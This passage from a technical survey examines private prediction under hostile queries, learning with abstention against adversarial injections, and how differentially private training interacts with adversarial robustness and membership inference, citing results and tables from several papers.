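The third step has to produce more new examples than the round started with. A noisy vote among k classifiers costs a privacy loss of about 1/k, and the total loss grows with the square root of the number of votes. About ε²k² votes therefore fit within a total loss of ε. When nearly all the classifiers agree, however, a method that checks only whether the vote is close can answer at almost no cost. If only a fraction α of honest queries lead to close votes, the predictor can answer about ε²k²/α queries. This exceeds n when

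n > d²/(αε²).

For example, if d = 1, α = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and n = 400, then 40 classifiers answer about 4,000 queries, ignoring constants. The predictor then has ten times as many examples as before.

However, the formula in the 2023 paper contains a constant factor above 10¹⁰ and grows with 1/α³ instead of 1/α. For thresholds with α = β = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it requires more than 10²⁴ examples.

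Because later answers depend on earlier queries, the predictor has to protect the queries too. Naor and colleagues require that an adversary learn almost nothing about any one query, even if the adversary chooses all the other inputs and sees all the other answers. The adversary does not see the answer to that query, which goes to the person who asked.

### How hostile queries spoil it

The privacy guarantee holds for any queries, but the accuracy guarantee assumes they all come from D. Suppose the honest queries are the six points 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and an adversary repeatedly sends the query 100. All the classifiers label it +1, which is correct and causes almost no privacy loss. But the next training set consists almost entirely of copies of 100, and every threshold up to 100 fits them. A part with no honest examples may produce a threshold at 50, which mislabels 7, 9 and 10. If most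 parts do so, the predictor mislabels these points even after the attack stops.

An adversary can also look for queries that split the vote, such as 5.5. Each one uses some of the privacy budget, and the algorithm fails once the budget is gone.

Naor and colleagues mention that updating the predictor with fresh unlabelled data from a separate source is one way to avoid poisoning through the queries. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, instead makes the predictor tolerate hostile queries. In Stemmer's model, each query comes from D with probability γ; otherwise, the adversary chooses it based on everything that has happened so far. With probability at least 1 − β, the predictor's current classifier must have an error of at most α on D at every moment.

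This guarantee covers only honest queries. With γ = 0.01, about 99% of the queries are hostile, and the predictor may answer all of them incorrectly. A slightly altered honest input also counts as hostile, so the definition allows a robust error R(h) of 100%. Robustness in Stemmer's sense means that hostile queries cannot damage the answers to honest ones, which differs from test-time robustness to perturbations.

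### The price of tolerating them

Stemmer adapts the general method of Naor and colleagues, and two things change in the calculation. All the hostile queries could lead to close votes, so the predictor can count on answering only ε²k² queries per round instead of ε²k²/α. Of these, only a fraction γ are honest. To end a round with at least as many honest examples as it started with, the predictor needs

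γε²k² ≥ n.

Substituting k = αn/d gives

n ≥ d²/(α²γε²),

which is 1/(αγ) times the number needed without hostile queries. The loss of cheap answers accounts for the factor 1/α, and the shortage of honest examples accounts for 1/γ.

For axis-aligned rectangles, Stemmer gives a better method that needs about

(p/(αε²))·log²(1/γ)

examples. The table compares the factors that depend on γ, using the natural logarithm and α = 0.1.

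| Fraction γ of honest queries | General method, 1/(αγ) | Rectangles, log²(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 21 |

The formula omits other logarithmic terms, which matter more when γ is close to 1, so the value of 0.5 does not mean that hostile queries save data. Between these two rows, the factors grow by similar multiples, 50 and 44. The gap between them widens at smaller γ. With one honest query in a million, the factors are 10 million and 191.

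In Stemmer's full theorem, γ appears inside a logarithm with the other parameters, but the theorem does not specify the power of that logarithm. With p = 10, β = 0.05, ε = 1 and a total δ of 0.1, the logarithm rises from 10.6 to 14.5 as γ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Even if the logarithm is raised to the fifth power, the number of examples rises less than fivefold.

### Why rectangles cost less

In one dimension, a rectangle is an interval. Stemmer's method stores only the smallest and largest positive examples. Suppose the true interval runs from 10 to 20 and the five smallest positive examples are 10.1, 10.3, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.8. A query at 3 is below all five, so the answer is −1. A query at 15 is above all five, so the answer is +1 if it is also below the largest stored examples. Neither answer depends much on any single stored example, so both cause almost no privacy loss.

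A query at 10.5 does use up some of the privacy budget, because it lies among the stored examples. But it also lies between two positive points, so its true label must be +1 and it can replace one of them. A hostile query that uses up some of the budget therefore also supplies a valid new example.

The method still needs enough honest queries before it can start a new phase, so when γ is small it waits longer, for a time proportional to 1/γ. The noise must then stay small over more queries, which adds only logarithmic factors to the number of initial examples. The method is also computationally efficient, unlike the general one, and the number of examples grows with p instead of p².

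Stemmer extends the method to decision stumps, which compare a single coordinate with a threshold. Stumps need only about log p in place of p. Over the real numbers, neither class is privately learnable in the usual sense.

Running forever also raises a problem with δ. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ten million queries, it would publish about ten records. To prevent this, δ has to be well below 1/T, where T is the number of queries, and the required training data then grows with a power of log T. Stemmer instead gives each successive record a smaller δ, so that the sum over all records stays below a fixed limit. If that limit is below 1/8, no adversary can recover a random record with probability 1/2 or more, and the amount of training data does not depend on T.

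### When every query may be hostile

If all the queries are hostile, γ is 0 and the predictor cannot use them as fresh training data. The predictor in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) therefore uses its original data throughout and answers a limited number of queries, T. The amount of data it needs grows only with a power of log T, instead of √T.

Yan's predictor also holds noisy votes among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, and again only close votes use much of the privacy budget. The new idea is to limit how many close votes can occur. After each one, the predictor answers at random and makes all its classifiers agree with that answer from then on. In a close vote, many classifiers choose each label, so some that fit the data well remain whichever answer the predictor gives.

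Suppose an adversary fixes a million queries in advance and the classifiers are thresholds. Thresholds can label a million points on a line in at most 1,000,001 ways. After a close vote, the random answer has at least an even chance of eliminating half or more of the remaining labellings. Twenty such reductions leave only one labelling, so all the classifiers agree on every remaining query. The predictor therefore has at most about 40 close votes on average.

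This counting argument fails if the adversary chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, because there is no fixed list of queries to label. For halfspaces, Yan uses a geometric argument instead. Each close vote adds a linear constraint on the weights, and only one solution remains after a number of close votes proportional to p.

The table shows the order of the number of training examples for each kind of query stream. It treats α, β, ε and δ as constants and ignores logarithmic factors except those in T.

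| Source of the queries | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Honest draws from D | d^1.5 |
| Honest draws from D, with the queries also private | d² |
| A fraction γ honest, with the queries also private | d²/γ |
| Hostile, all revealed in advance | d·log T |
| Hostile, fixed in advance but revealed one at a time | d^3.5·(log T)^3.5 |
| Hostile, each chosen after seeing earlier answers, halfspaces only | p^5.5·log T |
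| Hostile, each chosen after seeing earlier answers, any class | d·√T |

The improvement matters only for very long streams. Ignoring constants, (log T)^3.5 is smaller than √T only beyond about two billion queries, even with d = 1. With d = 10, the new bound is smaller only beyond about 10¹⁶ queries.

Yan's accuracy guarantee again covers only inputs from D, not the hostile queries. The predictor also protects the privacy of only its training data. A close vote on one person's query restricts all later answers, which may reveal what that person asked. It is still unknown whether a predictor can protect the queries as well, using an amount of data that grows only with a power of log T. The case of adaptive adversaries is also open for classes other than halfspaces.

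A predictor can do better if it learns the true label after each query. In *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, Sanyal (2026) considers classes with finite Littlestone dimension and counts mistakes on every query in an adversarial stream of T queries fixed in advance. An algorithm that publishes its whole classifier before each query must make on the order of (log T)^(2/3) mistakes on some stream when δ is about 1/log T. An algorithm that publishes only its answers makes at most on the order of (log log T)² mistakes. A published classifier reveals predictions at informative points even in rounds when the query is uninformative, while a single answer reveals only the prediction for that query.

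This separation applies in the limit of very long streams. At T = 10⁹, (log log T)² is still larger than (log T)^(2/3), at 9.2 versus 7.5, and the constant in the second bound grows doubly exponentially with the square of ℓ. The separation does not cover thresholds on the real line, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

### Refusing to answer

A predictor that may abstain can limit its mistakes even when some queries are hostile. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows arbitrary queries, not only small changes to honest inputs. The learner gets labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled queries, and must make few mistakes on the batch while abstaining on few honest inputs. It needs the option to abstain because some queries may be unlike anything in the training data. It needs to see the batch because an adversary who finds a single mistake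 could otherwise repeat it in every query.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches H for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many of the queries. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. In the six-point example, suppose the true threshold is 5, the trained one is 5.5, and the adversary sends 5.2 many times. The threshold at 5 agrees with the trained one on all six points but not on 5.2, so Rejectron rejects everything between 5 and 5.5, where there are no honest inputs.

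The rates of mistakes and wrongful rejections are both at most of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. Ordinary learning achieves an error rate of order d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies queries that arrive one at a time, with the true label revealed after each. Every mistake counts against the learner, as does abstaining on an honest query, but abstaining on a hostile query does not, so the learner can tolerate any number of hostile queries. If it knows D, the distribution of honest queries, a simple strategy works for thresholds. The learner tracks the interval in which the threshold might still lie and predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of that interval. Each mistake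 therefore at least halves the interval's probability. Once that probability falls below 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, the learner abstains on all queries inside the interval. Over a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one honest query on average.

For general classes and a known D, Goel and colleagues proved that mistakes and wrongful abstentions together total at most order d²·log T. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026), Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues reduced the number of mistakes to order d·log T, with at most two wrongful abstentions on average. With d = 10 and a million rounds, their learner makes at most 480 mistakes.

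The bounds on mistakes and wrongful abstentions are much higher if the learner does not know D. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that every class of finite VC dimension is still learnable when the adversary fixes the hostile queries in advance, with both bounds growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues lowered both to order √(dT), or about 1,000 each for d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants. A learner can accept more mistakes in exchange for fewer wrongful abstentions, or the reverse.

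Even for some classes with d = 1, the combined number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow on the order of √T. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs an adversary that divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and secretly makes one of these distributions the honest one. Until the learner discovers the relevant part of the true classifier, abstaining is wrongful with probability about 1/√T, and predicting is a mistake with about the same probability. Over T rounds, either choice leads to about √T errors in expectation.

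## What happens when private training and adversarial training are combined?

Most private neural networks come from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of training examples, computes how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect this movement. Each update has five steps:

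1. It draws a random batch, including each training example with a small fixed probability.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for every example in the batch.
3. It clips these gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the result by the batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

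With gradients clipped to length C = 1, one example can change their sum by a vector of length at most 1, and noise with standard deviation σ = 1.3 in every coordinate partly hides that change. In a network with 400,000 parameters and batches of 256, the noise in the average gradient has length about 1.3 × √400,000/256 ≈ 3.2, while the average clipped gradient has length at most 1. Training can still succeed because the noise has a new random direction in each update and mostly cancels over many updates.

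Each update uses up some privacy. The total ε depends on δ, σ, the sampling probability and the number of updates. It doesn't depend on C or the learning rate, because the noise grows in proportion to C and the learning rate rescales the gradients and the noise together. Two networks can therefore have the same privacy guarantee but very different accuracy and robustness.

Dividing by the batch size can also leak information. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual privacy accounting ignores this leak. Suppose every batch contains the whole dataset of 1,000 examples. Adding one more example makes the noise in the average 0.1% smaller. Someone who knows all the other records can estimate the size of the noise from a million parameters to within about 0.07%, which is precise enough to hint at whether the extra example was included. In the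 paper's tests on small datasets, the update procedures of four published methods leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data avoids this leak.

### Several altered copies of one example

Adversarial training replaces each example with an altered copy. This alone doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD as long as the attack uses only that example and the current parameters, because clipping still limits the example's influence to C.

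Suppose training uses ten altered copies of each example, and DP-SGD clips each copy's gradient separately to a maximum norm of C. One person's record can then change the gradient sum by up to 10C, so the same privacy guarantee requires ten times as much noise. De and colleagues (2022) avoid this by averaging the gradients of all copies of an example before clipping. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses their method with 50 copies per example, but for ordinary data augmentation rather than adversarial training.

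Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that computing a separate gradient for every example is already inefficient, and that adding altered copies greatly increases the time and memory needed. Batch normalisation, a common network component, also causes a problem. It rescales features using averages over the batch, so one example can affect the gradients of others, and clipping no longer limits that example's total influence. The backdoor experiments avoided this by freezing the averages at their values from earlier training on public images.

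Hayes and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with and without each method. The private networks had ε = 3.8, and the adversarially trained ones learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03% |
| Adversarial | 99.20% |
| Private | 96.10% |
| Private and adversarial | 94.43% |

Adversarial training slightly raised the accuracy of the non-private network but lowered that of the private network by 1.7 percentage points. It improved robustness in both networks, but slightly less in the private one. On CIFAR10, with ε = 8 and changes of up to 8/255, privacy reduced the benefit of adversarial training more than it did on MNIST.

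### Does robust training reveal more about the training data?

Membership inference is an attack that predicts whether an example was in the training set. If members and non-members are equally common, random guessing is right 50% of the time. The simplest version predicts "member" when the network is very confident in the correct label, because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

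Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, developed a version of membership inference for robust networks. It first alters the input as a test-time attacker would, then checks the network's confidence. This helps because adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. The table shows the results for CIFAR10 at a radius of 8/255, using whichever version of membership inference was more successful on each network.

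| Training method | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| TRADES | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

Song and colleagues also retrained the networks with a few training images left out. Omitting an image changed the robust network's confidence on that image more than the ordinary network's, so individual training images had more influence on the robust network.

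Three further defences train networks to have provable certificates of robustness. All three made membership inference easier on a small collection of face photographs, where the highest attack success rate rose from 55.85% for the ordinary network to 76.05%. None did so on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where the attacks were right at most 52.67% of the time against the certified networks and 57.12% against the ordinary one. The certified networks classified only 75% to 90% of their Fashion-MNIST training images correctly, so they had memorised little that an attacker could use. The claim that all six defences leak more is therefore not true for every dataset.

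The leak seems to come mainly from overfitting. When Song and colleagues combined adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST with a method to reduce overfitting, accuracy on test images under attack rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, and the share of membership guesses that were correct fell from 64.49% to 51.49%. However, accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 90.88% to 86.98%.

Models with certified robustness to altered inputs can also leak who or what was in their training data. Song and colleagues found that PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues' method for deriving certificates from differential privacy, made membership inference easier.

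All these figures are lower bounds on the leak, because a better attack could reveal more. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that earlier tests may have severely underestimated the risk, partly because average success rates hide individual examples that are easy to identify. Differential privacy gives an upper bound instead. With δ = 0, no attack can be right more often than

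e^ε/(1 + e^ε),

which is 88% for ε = 2. Such a guarantee therefore would not rule out an attack as successful as the one on the adversarially trained CIFAR10 network.

### Are privately trained networks easier to fool?

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared networks trained on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, neither of them adversarially trained. The private network was trained with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, giving an ε below 5 for δ = 10⁻⁶. On unaltered images it scored 96.53%, against 99.14% for the ordinary network. Under 40 steps of projected gradient descent with r = 0.1, it scored 60.89% against 80.44%, which widened the gap from 2.6 to almost 20 percentage points. The estimated distance to the nearest decision boundary was about 15% shorter for the private network. That network was also much less accurate when images were altered without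 an adversary. Adding fog reduced its accuracy to 27%, while the ordinary network scored 92%.

However, when Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping threshold well above 3, accuracy under strong single-step attacks rose again, so privacy appeared to improve robustness. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, traced this apparent benefit to gradient masking. Most of these networks' gradients were zero and some of the rest were very large, so attacks that follow gradients could not find the right direction, but other attacks still fooled the networks easily.

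To show this, Boenisch and colleagues used three attacks on 1,000 MNIST images that each network classified correctly. These included the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients because it uses only the predicted labels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives results for one of their two architectures, with changes measured in Euclidean distance.

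| Training | C | σ | Change needed to fool the network on every image | Boundary Attack success, distance 1 | Boundary Attack success, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | none | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Clipping without noise | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| Private | 1 | 1.3 | 1.37 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Private | 10 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Private | 10 | 2 | 0.29 | 98.3% | 100% |

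The private networks with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, because they differ only in C. Yet the one with C = 1 was about as robust as the ordinary network, while the one with C = 10 was far less robust. Privacy itself therefore cannot explain most of the loss of robustness. On LeNet, the second architecture, the private network was somewhat less robust than the ordinary one even with C = 1. The change needed to fool the network fell from 1.21 to 1.06, and the Boundary Attack's success rate at distance 1 rose from 27.5% to 38.5%.

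Relying on a single attack can be misleading. Another private network, with C = 5 and σ = 2, appeared more robust than the ordinary network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed a larger change, 1.34, to fool it. But the Boundary Attack at distance 1 fooled the private network on 95.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Cresswell cites these percentages as success rates for membership inference, but they measure attacks on test images, not leaks of training data.

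### How noise can weaken a network

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how noise from DP-SGD accumulates in a small convolutional network. Each input has two patches of p coordinates, one containing a useful feature and the other only random noise. The random part of each weight vector grows with every update, and an adversary can exploit it by aligning the perturbation with that part.

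For a Euclidean adversary, their upper bound on the loss under attack contains a term of order

r·√p·(C·s + ν·√(p·s))/m,

where s is the number of updates, m is the number of neurons per class and ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of an update. A further term depends on the starting weights. With ν fixed, four times as many updates double the part that comes from privacy noise. But to keep the same ε over four times as many updates, ν must also double, so this part quadruples.

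This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that private networks are less robust than ordinary ones. The bound is also on the loss, which depends on the scale of the weights even though the predicted labels do not.

Xu and Chen's experiments also don't settle whether private networks are less robust than ordinary ones. With ε = 3 and changes of up to 4/255, a private CIFAR10 network scored 58% on unaltered images and 3% under attack. Their table has no non-private network, and the ordinary network of Tsipras and colleagues scored only 0.08% under attack at the same radius. On MNIST, Xu and Chen shrank the digits by adding borders to the images. At a padding ratio of 62%, accuracy fell only from 97% to 94% on unaltered images, but from 95% to 20% under attack. Smaller digits could make an ordinary network less robust too.

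The noise in private gradient descent can also make a two-layer network more accurate, as *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) shows on learning tasks constructed to demonstrate this effect. The result concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Hayes and colleagues identify a different difficulty for networks that train for both goals. For a linear classifier, a Euclidean attack makes the loss curve more sharply when the weight vector w is short. Their formula for the greatest curvature at the best solution is

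r/(2‖w‖₂).

With r = 0.1, the curvature is 0.05 for a weight vector w of length 1 and 0.005 for one of length 10. Clipping tends to keep w short, so a small C and a large r both increase the curvature. Across thousands of MNIST classifiers, Hayes and colleagues found that solutions with more curvature usually had lower test accuracy, whether they varied C or ε.

### Clipping threshold and learning rate

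*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, by Zhang and Bu, reaches the opposite conclusion about private training. It recommends a small clipping threshold, C, and a large learning rate. The two settings have to be chosen together because, if every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the update unchanged, including its noise. Raising C from 1 to 10 at a fixed learning rate, as Boenisch and colleagues did, makes the noise in each update ten times as large.

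Zhang and Bu trained CIFAR10 networks with ε = 2 and rescaled every gradient to length 1, which leaves only the learning rate to choose. They tried eight learning rates each for private and ordinary training, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at a radius of 2/255. The table compares the networks that were most accurate on unaltered images and those that were most accurate under attack.

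| Chosen for | Training | Learning rate | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| Accuracy | Private | 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% |
| Robustness | Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| Robustness | Private | 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% |

Privacy appears to halve robustness when both networks are tuned for ordinary accuracy, but when both are tuned for robustness, the private network is 1.5 points more robust and almost 5 points less accurate on unaltered images. The ordinary network with a learning rate of 1/16 also beats six of the eight private networks on both robustness and accuracy.

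Larger leads appear elsewhere in the paper. With a network pretrained on public data, private training gave 69% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255, 16 points more than ordinary training. How much of these leads comes from privacy depends on whether the ordinary network's learning rate was also chosen for robustness.

Zhang and Bu attribute the benefit to clipping. In their linear model, one class is more spread out than the other and produces larger gradients, which pull the decision boundary towards the position with the lowest error on unmanipulated inputs. Clipping makes all gradients the same length, so the boundary can end up closer to the most robust position. Their experiments support this explanation, since networks trained with clipping but no noise were about as robust as ordinary ones, or more robust.

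Tuning therefore explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Both earlier MNIST studies used a learning rate of 0.05 throughout, which was not chosen for robustness. Weak attacks explain why large thresholds seemed to help, but not why private networks did worse, because the Boundary Attack confirmed many of those losses in robustness. The possibility of a weak attack also casts some doubt on the private CIFAR10 network's 1.5-point lead, which was measured only with projected gradient descent.

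Different privacy levels probably explain less, since Zhang and Bu found that changing ε affected robustness less than changing the threshold or the learning rate. In tests by Boenisch and colleagues, adding noise at a fixed threshold reduced robustness, but much more at a threshold of C = 10 than at C = 1. When the noise σ rose from 0 to 3 on LeNet, the change needed to fool the network fell from 1.11 to 1.01 with C = 1, and from 1.12 to 0.15 with C = 10.

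The studies also differ in pretraining, which may help more when the public images closely resemble the private ones. Xu and Chen pretrained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on upright CIFAR10 images, then trained it privately on rotated ones. On test images that had the same rotation and had not been attacked, its accuracy was 91% at 0 degrees, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. They did not report its accuracy under attack.
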